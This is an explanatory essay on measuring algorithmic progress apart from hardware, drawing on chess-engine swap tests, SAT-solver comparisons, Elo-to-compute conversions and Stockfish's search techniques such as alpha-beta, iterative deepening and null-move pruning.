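# Algorithmic speed-ups in chess, Go and quantum chemistry, and what they show about progress without faster hardware

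## How to measure progress that does not come from faster hardware

Chess programs, Go programs and the programs chemists use to calculate the properties of molecules have improved for decades, partly because chips performed more operations per second and users bought more chips. The programs also made better use of each operation. A newer program may find a better move on the same machine as its predecessor, or calculate a molecule's energy just as accurately with fewer operations. The historical record can help us estimate how much programs would still improve if computers stopped getting faster, but it mixes the two sources of progress because new programs usually appeared on new machines.

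Measuring compute, the number of operations a program performs, makes it possible to separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware. Time and money are poor substitutes because faster chips and changing prices affect them even when the number of operations stays the same. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an example from image recognition. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training a neural network to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold. Dollar costs also reflect better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware. For neural networks, compute also has to be divided into training compute, which developers use once to produce the network, and running compute, which the finished program uses each time it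 picks a move or calculates a molecule.

If compute is the unit, the natural measure of how much better a new program is than an old one is its speed-up factor, which is the compute the old program needs for a given result divided by the compute the new program needs for the same result.

### Game trees and skipped branches

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. Every position the program examines counts as one node. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) calculate in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that with ten moves available at every turn, looking four turns ahead produces 10,000 final positions, and looking six turns ahead produces a million. Real chess positions offer between 30 and 40 moves, so the tree grows even faster.

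A chess program cannot follow every line to checkmate, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation, a formula that turns a position into a number. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan lists typical values: a knight or bishop is worth 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook about 5 and a queen 8.5 to 10, with adjustments for king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure. The program then works backwards from these numbers using a method called minimax, which assumes the move with the highest value at the program's own turns and the move with the lowest at the opponent's.

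Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax but examines fewer positions. Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program examines all three replies to A and finds that the most damaging one leaves it 3 pawns ahead, so A is worth 3. The first reply it examines to B leaves it only 2 ahead. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, which is less than A guarantees. The program therefore skips the other two replies to B and everything that would have followed from them. The replies to C leave it 5, 4 and 6 ahead, so C is worth 4 and the program plays it, having evaluated seven of the nine positions.

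The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves and replies. If it had started with B, it would have skipped nothing and evaluated all nine positions. If it had started with C and looked first at the strongest reply to each of the other moves, it would have needed only five. In the best case, Regan explains, alpha-beta reduces the work from about *m*<sup>*d*</sup> positions to about *m*<sup>*d*/2</sup>, where *m* is the number of moves per position and *d* the depth. With 36 moves per position, the count at depth 4 drops from 1.7 million to about 1,300, a speed-up factor of roughly 1,300. At depth 6 it drops from 2.2 billion to about 47,000, a factor of about 47,000. The speed-up factor for the same technique therefore depends on how far ahead the program searches.

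Counting nodes is a convenient but imperfect way to measure work, because programs differ in how much computation they do per node. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist compared two ways of evaluating positions within one version of Stockfish, a leading free chess program. At very high node counts, the version with a neural network matched the older hand-written evaluation with a sixteenth of the nodes, but each node took about twice as long, so it needed about an eighth of the running time.

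### Scaling exponent and prefactor

In many other calculations, those of quantum chemistry among them, the cost grows as a power of the size of the problem:

cost = *a* × *n*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *n* is the size of the problem, for instance the number of atoms, or the number of mathematical functions used to describe the electrons. The power *k* is the scaling exponent, and the constant *a* is the prefactor. With an exponent of 3, doubling the size multiplies the amount of computation by eight.

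A method with a lower exponent is always faster on large enough problems, but the prefactor affects how large they must be. If an old method takes *n*³ operations on a problem of size *n* and a new one takes 100*n*², the new method needs ten times as many operations at size 10, the same number at size 100, and a tenth as many at size 1,000. The speed-up therefore depends on the problem size at which it is measured.

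Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* and found the effect on a large scale. For nearest-neighbour search, the task of finding the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement was 15-fold on a hundred items and about 4 million-fold on a hundred million. Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 method for multiplying matrices is the extreme case of a bad prefactor. It has an excellent exponent, but its constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. Such cases seem to be unusual, since in the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full operation count, prefactors had not systematically grown as exponents fell.

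### From rating points to compute

Games need a measure of quality before anyone can speak of "the same result", and the usual one is the Elo rating. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by *D* points, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. A lead of 200 gives just under 76%, and 400 points give ten-to-one odds, or 91%. On the human scale a master stands at about 2200 and a grandmaster at 2500, while the highest rating any person had reached by Regan's account was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

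The difference between two ratings is meaningful only if both come from the same pool of players. The Stockfish developers caution in their FAQ that ratings from different pools are hard to compare, and that measuring the difference between top programs accurately takes tens of thousands of games.

Converting points into compute requires knowing how many points a program gains when its compute doubles. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports a rule of thumb from chess forums of 60 points per doubling of processor speed. At that rate, a new program that rates 300 points above its predecessor on the same machine has gained the equivalent of five doublings, a speed-up factor of 2⁵, or 32. In general, the factor is 2 raised to the power (points gained ÷ points per doubling).

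The exchange rate sits in an exponent, so small errors in it change the result a lot. Thompson and colleagues found that across the history of chess programs, a tenfold increase in compute goes with 242 more points, or 73 per doubling. At that rate, the same 300 points correspond to a factor of about 17, compared with about 180 at 40 points per doubling. But their figure compares different programs from different decades, so some of the 73 points probably come from better software. Playing a program against itself at different search depths gives a cleaner measurement. Ken Thompson did this with his chess machine Belle and found about 200 points for each extra turn of look-ahead. If an extra turn takes six times the compute, as it does with well-ordered alpha-beta search, that is 77 points per doubling.

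Belle's gains shrank once the search went beyond seven turns, and later programs show the same pattern. The hobbyist who tested Stockfish ran it at settings from one node per move to 256 million, and each doubling added less until the gains were almost zero, though only a few hundred games support the results at the high end. Because the gains diminish, no single rate converts rating points into doublings of computation. If the first doubling is worth 60 points and each later one is worth 5 points less than the one before, a 300-point gain takes six and a half doublings, or about 90 times the computation, compared with 32 times at a constant 60 points per doubling.

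Some of the decline in Elo gained per doubling of computing time comes from the Elo scale itself. Strong programs draw most of their games, which pulls the score towards 50%, and the formula converts a score near 50% into a small rating difference. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported tests in which the gain fell much less with each doubling once he left out the draws.

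The same rating lead can correspond to different speed-ups, depending on the length of the games. According to *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, version 17 of the program leads version 14 by about 165 points both in very fast games (10 seconds per side plus a small increment) and in games six times as long. But version 14 needs about six times as much thinking time to match version 17 in the fast games and about 16 times as much in the longer ones, because extra time helps a program less when it already has plenty. With a more balanced set of openings, the lead in fast games falls to 108 points, while the time handicap that evens the match falls only from a factor of a little over six to a little over five. Speed-up factors are harder to obtain than rating differences, but here they changed less with the choice of openings.

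### Four methods

The simplest way to isolate software progress is to run the old program and the new one on the same computer. Solvers for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, are well suited to this because their makers have released dated versions for decades. Hernandez and Brown discuss a test of such releases on 1,892 problems in which speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a factor of several hundred thousand, compared with roughly 1,500 from hardware over the same period. They add that the man who designed the benchmark and ran the analysis was the chief executive of a solver company. The choice of machine can also bias the result, since an old program may make poor use of a newer chip.

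The same-result method holds the outcome fixed and counts the compute each program needs to reach it, which gives the speed-up factor directly, without any conversion. Hernandez and Brown applied it to image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the target. They found that by 2019 the training compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44, while hardware improved by a factor of 11. The result depends on the exact target. AlexNet came within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

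In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve to more than 200 published language models and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. A single rate assumes that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training both the older LSTM and the Transformer that displaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lax target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. A speed-up factor for neural networks, like one for alpha-beta search, therefore needs to be reported with its target and scale.

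When nobody has run a controlled comparison, researchers use the residual method, which estimates how much of the total progress hardware explains and credits the rest to software. The method assumes a fixed value for each doubling of hardware, so any error in that value changes the estimate for software. Suppose programs gained 1,000 points while computers doubled in speed ten times. Software accounts for 400 of those points if each doubling is worth 60, but only 200 if each is worth 80. Grace used this approach for much of her survey. Thompson and colleagues did something similar with a regression, in which compute explained 88% of the variation in chess strength and left 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. It is hard to treat that 12% as software's contribution, because compute and software improved over the same years and a regression on compute alone attributes their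 joint effect to compute.

The swap test, the most demanding of the four, runs the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old one. A full version also runs each program on its original machine. Chess enthusiasts have tried the swap test, but the most carefully documented example comes from another field.

### The SAT time leap

The task in a satisfiability (SAT) problem is to find out whether a long logical formula can be made true by setting each of its basic statements to true or false. Chip designers and planners meet such problems, and programmers have held solving competitions since the early 1990s. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019. Each group ran on both a Pentium III from 1999 and an Intel server bought in 2019. Each solver got 200 problems, with 900 seconds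 for each problem and up to 512 megabytes of memory. Old solvers were hard to collect because the source code of one seems to be lost and another would no longer start.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

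New solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new machine solved 80. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and the table supports that as long as one compares only these two combinations.

The benefit of newer hardware varied widely between solvers. Twenty years of hardware progress raised the number of problems solved by Grasp, from 1996, only from 73 to 76, but raised the number for siege, from 2003, from 37 to 93. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, yet on the Pentium it solved fewer problems than either of the other modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern chips, though they say they have no good explanation. The test also has limits.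 The old solvers ran with a modern operating system and compiler, and the problems had to be chosen so that both generations could solve some of them. The new solvers on the new machine also came close to the maximum of 200, so their lead might have been larger on harder problems.

### Who gets the credit

Even a complete swap test does not say what percentage of progress came from software. An invented chess example shows why.

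| Elo rating | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2700 |
| New program | 2700 | 2900 |

Strength rose by 500 points in all. Starting from the top left of the table, if the program changes first, software adds 300 points and the new machine then adds 200. If the machine changes first, hardware adds 300 and software then adds 200. Software's share is therefore 60% or 40%, depending on the order, and nothing in the table favours either order. Both measure real gains, but the gains overlap because a program that already finds most of what matters gains less from a faster machine, and a fast machine makes up for some of the faults of a poor program.

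In the SAT results, unlike in the invented chess case, better solvers and better hardware reinforced each other. The new solvers solved 41 more problems than the old ones on the old computer and 111 more on the new one. Software therefore accounts for 30% of the total rise from 53 to 191 problems if we count it before hardware, and 80% if we count it after. That gap is wider than in the chess case.

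The same problem arises when software improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes to language models separately. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of 7.9.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the credit by averaging each side's contribution over every possible order. Ho and colleagues describe it in an earlier study of image recognition. In the invented example it gives 250 points to each side. The rule is fair and repeatable, but it is a convention for sharing credit, and no experiment could prove it right. For someone who wants to know what happens when hardware stops improving, the share matters less than the table's figure for what software adds on a given machine. The new program would have added 300 points if hardware had stayed at the old level, but the 200 points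 it adds on the new hardware are the better guide if hardware stops improving now. Both figures assume that programmers would have found the same improvements without faster machines to work on.

### Selection bias

All four methods need records, which are far better in some fields than in others. Grace warns that the problems people write about may be those where progress was especially fast, that authors sometimes pick examples to make a point, and that easily measured qualities tend to improve faster than others. Her SAT data show how large the distortion can be. Among problems that recurred between competitions, the best solving time fell by 35% on average over two years. A retrospective list that a researcher compiled to illustrate fast progress includes a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, on hardware that the list does not identify. She therefore trusts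 competitions more, since the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the outcome.

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid selection bias by including every family of algorithms described as important in any of 57 textbooks. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. For problems of a million items, 30% of the families had improved faster than hardware. In 2010, a council of scientific advisers to the US president claimed that software gains in many areas vastly exceeded those from faster processors, but Sherry and Thompson note that its evidence came only from linear solvers.

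Chess and Go are prone to the same selection bias. Thompson and colleagues picked them partly because both were famous tests of human skill and had therefore attracted much work. The textbook survey cannot show how unusual the two games are, because it covers only exact algorithms with provably correct answers, and chess programs do not produce such answers on a full board.

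## Chess programs swapped between old and new computers

Chess has no swap test as carefully documented as the one for SAT solvers. Hobbyists ran most of the experiments, and few of them used old computers. They usually simulated a slower machine by running a program on a modern computer with less time or a lower limit on the number of positions it could search. This method is accurate only if speed is the sole difference between the machines, but old computers also had less memory and simpler chips.

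### Stockfish 8 at 1990s speeds

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how strong a modern chess program would be on an old PC. He used Stockfish 8, which had no neural network and was rated about 3,400 on modern hardware at tournament speed. He slowed it down by capping the number of nodes it could search in a game, and kept its memory at one gigabyte. It played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs used to calibrate the ratings.

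He then used old benchmark results to convert node counts into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and MIPS into calendar years. Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, the rating of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, reaches 70 MIPS. Hippke estimated the program's rating at about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common home computer in 1997. If this is right, an ordinary desktop computer with the right program could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

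Hippke measured games only on his own machine, not on a 486 or Pentium II, so he had to use a conversion to match node limits to old computers. He estimated the error in compute at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%, which looks too confident. In a later exchange he cited a benchmark list in which a Pentium 150 reaches 5,626 nodes a second at 282 MIPS, while a modern Ryzen processor reaches 14.4 million at 304,510 MIPS. The old chip therefore searches 20 nodes per million instructions and the new one 47, so converting through MIPS makes old machines look more than twice as fast as they were. Hippke accepted a correction of about a factor of two, which he equated with 18 months of hardware progress. This would move the date for Kasparov's level from 1994 to about 1996.

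The compute needed to reach 3,000 points is even less certain. One passage of the 2020 post puts it at a few thousand MIPS, but another implies that half the compute of a Pentium 200 is enough, which would be under 200 MIPS by the same benchmark list. The lower figure seems more likely. Going from several thousand MIPS to 68 takes five or six halvings, and it would be surprising if a program at such low speeds lost only 150 points over that many.

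Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021, using node speeds instead of MIPS. When he halved the time from 90 to 45 seconds a game, Stockfish 8 lost only 14 points over 100 games, but the loss per halving grew steeply with further halvings. He described the new curve as quantitatively different from the old one but similar in shape.

### Deep Blue's hardware

Deep Blue ran on 30 linked IBM computers, each with a 120 MHz processor, and on 480 chips built only for chess. Rubery (2024), a newspaper chess columnist, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second, with peaks of a billion. In a benchmark that Hippke used for his 2021 curve, Stockfish 8 examined about 6,200 positions a second on a Pentium 75, so Deep Blue examined roughly 30,000 times as many. Thompson and colleagues report that Deep Blue's engineers, when planning the machine, expected to gain 200 rating points for each tenfold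 increase in speed. By that rule, Stockfish's 30,000-fold disadvantage in speed should lower its rating by about 900 points. If Stockfish 8 on a slow Pentium did play at Kasparov's level, better software had made up for nearly all of that difference.

The comparison is loose, because a dedicated chip and Stockfish do different amounts of work to examine a position, and no one played the match. Hippke placed Deep Blue at 2900 on his chart but called the choice a bit arbitrary, since the only evidence is a close six-game match with Kasparov. Coding Horror's *Chess* cites a January 2006 estimate that matching Deep Blue on speed alone would still take 24 machines with two dual-core processors each.

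### Two ratios

Slowing down a new program is only half of a swap test. Christiano (2021), an AI safety researcher, asked for both halves in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He wanted two numbers:

- **The old-machine ratio.** Run the old program on the hardware of its day and find how little compute the new program needs to play equally well. If it needs 1% as much, the ratio is 100.
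- **The new-machine ratio.** Run the new program on the hardware of its own day and find how much compute the old program needs to keep up. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the ratio is 10,000.

The old-machine and new-machine ratios are both speed-up factors, taken at different levels of play. They would be equal if better software simply did the same work with fewer operations. Christiano expected them to differ because programmers write for the computers they have. A programmer in 1995 had no reason to keep a technique that helps only after millions of nodes, or to support more memory than customers owned. A 1995 program therefore wastes part of the extra compute on a modern machine. A modern program is also inefficient on an old machine, because it does preparatory work that a short search is too short to benefit from. So the new-machine ratio combines better software with adaptation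 to bigger computers, while the old-machine ratio comes closer to measuring better software alone. The old-machine ratio may even be too low, since few people still try to improve chess programs for 1995 computers.

However, a gap between the ratios does not prove adaptation, because any saving that grows with search depth, like that of alpha-beta search, produces the same pattern. Suppose an old program follows three moves at every turn and a new one follows two. The old program searches about 58 times as many positions as the new one at a depth of ten turns, and about 3,300 times as many at twenty.

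Hippke's first experiment covers only old computers. He estimated that Stockfish 8's advantage over the programs of the time was equivalent to at most 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and found that the advantage was smaller on machines as slow as the 386.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In reply to Christiano, Hippke tested an old program with extra compute. He compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, and picked a good desktop processor for each year, the Intel i7-4770K and the AMD 5950X. Using all their cores, the processors run Stockfish at 10 million and 78 million nodes a second, a factor of about eight. He varied the thinking time rather than swapping the processors, used games of 30 seconds or less, and advised at least 100 games per setting. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with a range of 30 to 35. The eightfold hardware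 gain closed 189 points of the gap, which is 50% of the 379 points separating the two versions on CCRL, a rating list that compares many programs, or 30% of the 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests of new versions against old.

These figures are inconsistent. Eight times the compute is three doublings, so 189 points works out at 63 per doubling. Thirty-two times is five doublings, so the last two would have to close the rest of the gap by adding 95 points each if the gap is 379, or 221 each if it is 631, although each doubling normally adds less than the one before. At a steady 63 points, five doublings close only 315. Either the gap in Hippke's fast games was no more than about 315 points, or one of his two measurements is off. Another conversion rate does not resolve the inconsistency. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a constant from the Stockfish project that works out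 at 99 points per doubling. At that rate, 32-fold compute is worth 496 points, which falls between the two gaps, but eightfold compute is worth 297, not 189.

Hardware's share of the progress would be 33% or 23%, depending on which rating gap is used, whereas Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% and algorithms the rest. Both rating gaps, 379 and 631 points, compare the two Stockfish versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. Dividing the 189-point hardware gain by them gives its ratio to the software gain rather than its share of the total. The total gain from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 one would be 189 plus 379 points, or 189 plus 631.

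The factor of 32 doesn't depend on ratings and is the most useful number in the experiment. Over those eight years, better software was equivalent to five doublings of compute, and better hardware provided three. Hippke also tested the reverse direction, giving Stockfish 3 ten million nodes a move, and found that Stockfish 13 kept up using 375,000. This is a factor of 27, from only ten games. The two ratios are about the same, so the test shows no clear sign of adaptation over the eight years.

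### Fritz and Rebel

Christiano based his own comparison on graphs that Hippke had made for him. It starts in 1995, when Fritz won the computer world championship. With Stockfish 8 instead of Fritz, a team could have won on about 50 times less compute. With the old software on modern hardware, it could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less money. Christiano judged software to be several times less important than hardware on this measure, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

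He added that the order reverses for play at the 2015 level, because old programs can barely reach that level even with extra compute. A reader of his comparison suggested a formula that produces such a reversal. If a rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and compute grows exponentially, then the yearly gain from hardware shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed, while the yearly gain from software stays constant. Hardware therefore dominates early on and software later. The reader fitted the formula by eye, so it is only a rough description.

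Hippke planned to use Fritz for the other half of the test, but its early versions cannot communicate with modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6, which rated 2415 on a Pentium 90. He rented a server and gave Rebel and Stockfish 13 one processor core each, 128 megabytes of memory, and 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds a move. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. Hippke calculated a gap of 941 points, plus or minus 63. Since Stockfish 13 rated 3630 at that speed, Rebel's rating was 2689, only 274 points higher than on the Pentium, with about 200 times the compute.

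Hippke used these numbers to credit hardware with 23% of the total rise of 1,215 points and software with 77%. The split depends on counting hardware first. In his earlier experiment, Stockfish 8 rated about 2850 on a 486, 435 points above Rebel on the somewhat faster Pentium 90, so counting software first gives it little more than a third of the rise. The ratings also come from different pools, which may be why 200 times the compute seems to have raised Rebel's rating so little. Hippke concluded that diminishing returns reduce hardware's share from about 50% over ten years to 22% over 25, but most of that fall disappears once the share for Stockfish 3 and 13 is corrected to 33% or 23%.

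### The phone and the desktop

A better-known match took place in 2014, after two strong players claimed that chess programs had improved over the previous decade only because computers had. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, responded by running Komodo 8, then at the top of the rating lists, on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, on a desktop PC with a quad-core i7. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search 20 turns deep from the opening position. The programs played six games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, with each program playing White once from each of three openings. Komodo won four games and drew two.

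Six games is a small sample, but a draw would have been enough to refute the claim. If the two sides had been equally strong and half of all games ended in draws, Komodo would have scored five points or more in about one match in fifty. The factor of 50 is less certain for Shredder, since Silver measured it with Komodo. Silver's report appeared on the website of ChessBase, which was selling Komodo 8, but it includes the moves of every game.

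*Some fun with Komodo 8*, by Laskos, compared Komodo 8 with Shredder 6, from 2002, on the same machine. When both searched ten turns deep, they played about equally well, with Komodo scoring 48 points out of 100. Komodo searched 64,000 positions per move to reach that depth, while Shredder searched 2.3 million, 36 times as many. Laskos estimated that Shredder also took twice as long per position, and that Komodo was about 80 times faster overall. In his timed match, however, the programs' speeds per position differed by only a fifth, which would make Komodo about 45 times faster. With equal time (one minute a game plus a small increment), Komodo won 99.5 to 0.5.

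### Tests since 2022

Recent tests use much larger handicaps. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci reports a 2026 match between Stockfish 18 and Houdini 6, a top program from before neural networks became standard for evaluating positions. Both ran on one core of the same Intel i5 processor. Houdini had 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move, and Stockfish had a hundredth of each. Stockfish won 65.5 to 34.5 over 100 games, a rating lead of about 110 Elo points. Against 20 modern programs at the same odds, Houdini scored 52.5% after 240 games. Another forum member objected that Houdini 6 derived from Stockfish's code. If so, the match compares two stages of one line of development, which is still a fair way to measure progress.

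A user called EvilNalu tested the most extreme handicap in an experiment that appeared in Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025). He ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap 15-year-old phone, and slowed it further to 1,600 nodes a second. Its opponent was Stockfish 1.0, running at 1.8 million nodes a second on one core of a desktop i7. EvilNalu rated Stockfish 1.0 at 2850 because it did slightly better than a program that had drawn a match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. The desktop had 90 minutes a game plus 60 seconds a move. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 out of 100 with a thirtieth of that time, equivalent to about 50 nodes a second with the full time, and 59.5 with a fifteenth.

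Stockfish 17.1 therefore matched its opponent while searching between an 18,000th and a 36,000th as many nodes. It takes longer over each node: EvilNalu measured it examining only 35% as many per second as Stockfish 6 on the same machine. Even after a correction of that size, it needed thousands of times less running time. At such low node counts, a single doubling was worth about 170 points, compared with the 14 that Hippke measured for Stockfish 8 at full speed.

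The result also bears on Hippke's suspicion in 2020 that little was left to gain at the speed of a 486, because no algorithm can do much on so slow a machine. Around the same time, a forum user whom lkaufman (2020) quotes in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* estimated that Stockfish 11 on a 386 could compete with grandmasters rated 2650 to 2700. EvilNalu estimates that Stockfish 17.1 would be rated above 3,000 on a 386, if it could run on one. Neither estimate comes from games on a 386, but they suggest that software kept improving on very slow computers even though nobody was trying to improve it for them.

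Kominek's *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core* provides the best evidence on how the factor changes with the level of play. He played Stockfish 17.1 at fixed search depths against the same program at fixed node counts, with about 650 games per setting, and then matched those depths to the ones at which Stockfish 1.9.1 plays equally well. Direct matches would have taken too long, so he inferred the old version's node counts from its typical search at each depth. The table lists his results with the others that give nodes per move for both programs.

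| Old and new program | New program, nodes per move | Old program, nodes per move | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 375,000 | 10 million | 27 |
| Shredder 6 and Komodo 8 | 64,000 | 2.3 million | 36 |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 20,000 | 16 million | 800 |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1, lower level | 8,000 | 4 million | about 500 |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 and 17.1, higher level | 32,000 | 256 million | about 8,000 |

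To get from the lower of Kominek's two levels to the higher, the new version needed four times as many nodes and the old one needed 64 times as many. The difference Christiano expected between his ratios therefore appears here, over a longer period than Stockfish 3 to 13. These results aren't enough to separate the effect of adaptation from that of better pruning.

Three other tests, not all of them recent, support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Zhukov (2025), in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, posted a match on 2020 hardware in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, had 1,000 times as much time as a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Another participant described the outcome as a crushing defeat for Fruit. In the larger node-limit experiment behind *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000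 nodes a move to beat Fruit 2.1. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (2025) describes one game in which Stockfish 1.9.1 lost to version 17.1 despite having 120 times as much time.

### Objections

Old computers had far less memory than these tests allow. Chess programs keep a table of positions they have already analysed, and Hippke admitted that the gigabyte he gave Stockfish 8 was a stretch for a 486, though he found that table size makes only a few points' difference to Stockfish. In Zhukov's thread, the programmer Christopher Whittington objected more broadly that neural evaluation and several of Stockfish's best search techniques work only because memory became plentiful and processors fast. He would credit most of the improvement to hardware.

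Others in the thread gave reasons to doubt that memory matters so much. One had fitted a neural evaluation like Stockfish's into 320 kilobytes. Zhukov pointed to ice4, a 4,096-byte chess program rated 3151 on CCRL, although a short program may still use a lot of memory while it runs. A contributor to *The future of computer chess* argued that an engine written for the 6502, an 8-bit processor of the home-computer era, would be far weaker than Stockfish even with a 64-gigabyte table.

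Nobody has tested a modern program on a machine as small as the Mephisto Nigel Short, a 1993 chess computer with a 5 MHz 6502 processor, 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory. It is rated 1950 on the Swedish list. One participant guessed that present knowledge could add at least 200 points on the same hardware, if somebody paid a programmer to try.

Opening books and endgame tables matter less. Christiano wanted to exclude them if producing them had taken more compute than the old programmers had available, and Hippke's later tests used neither. Hippke estimates that the largest endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 rating points, and that opening books add little.

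Self-play is a more serious problem, because a program's advantage over its own earlier or slower versions exaggerates its advantage over other opponents. This is why the two gaps between Stockfish 3 and 13 differ by a factor of 1.7. In the Stockfish 8 experiment, the error would understate software's contribution, because if self-play exaggerated the rating points that the program lost as it slowed down, the slowed version was stronger than 2850. Matches that find the handicap at which two programs score equally largely avoid the problem, which is a good reason to prefer them to rating differences.

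None of these precautions accounts for the computers used to develop the software. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 over later versions to exclude the compute spent on training neural networks, but its developers still had fast machines for testing their changes. The same contributor who dismissed the 64-gigabyte table argued that one could beat every old program on its own hardware by taking the best engine of the time and optimising all its parameters. He counted that as software progress, but said it was not practical when those machines were new. A team given the code of Stockfish 8 in 1995 could have immediately cut the compute it needed by a factor of 50. Swap tests cannot show how long that team would have taken to write the code itself with only 1995 computers for testing.

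## How Stockfish gains strength on the same machine

Stockfish has gained strength on the same machine in two ways. It follows fewer moves from each position, so it searches deeper with the same number of nodes, and it evaluates positions more accurately. Most of the changes its developers accept are tiny, and each has to pass tests over thousands of games. The largest single gain came in 2020, when a small neural network replaced hand-written rules for most of the evaluation.

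### Narrowing the search

Alpha-beta search depends on good move ordering, so the program needs a good guess at the best move before it searches. It gets this guess through iterative deepening, which means searching one turn deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous search. If each extra turn multiplies the number of nodes by six, all the earlier searches together examine only a fifth as many nodes as the last one. After that first move, programs usually try captures of valuable pieces, then quiet moves that led to cut-offs elsewhere in the tree.

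The table of positions already analysed saves work because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For each position, it stores the value found, the depth of the search and the best move. When the program reaches a position again, it can reuse the value if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise, it tries the stored move first. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, each entry in Stockfish's table takes 10 bytes, so a megabyte holds about 100,000 positions.

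The benefit of a large table depends on how many nodes the program searches. *Useful data* reports tests of Stockfish 15.1 with tables of different sizes. In games of four minutes a side plus 2.4 seconds a move, cutting the table from 256 megabytes to 64 made no measurable difference, but cutting it to 1 megabyte lowered Stockfish's rating by 95 Elo points. In games a quarter as long, cutting it from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered the rating by 48 points. Old, slow machines fill less of the table, so their small memory handicaps them less than it would a modern processor.

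Null-move pruning and late-move reductions save much more work, but unlike alpha-beta they can make the program overlook the best move. Null-move pruning relies on the fact that making a move is nearly always better than passing. The program lets one side pass and then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program skips the full search. If each extra turn multiplies the number of nodes by six, a search three turns shallower examines 1/216 as many. The method fails in positions where passing would be better than any legal move, so programs switch it off in many endgames.

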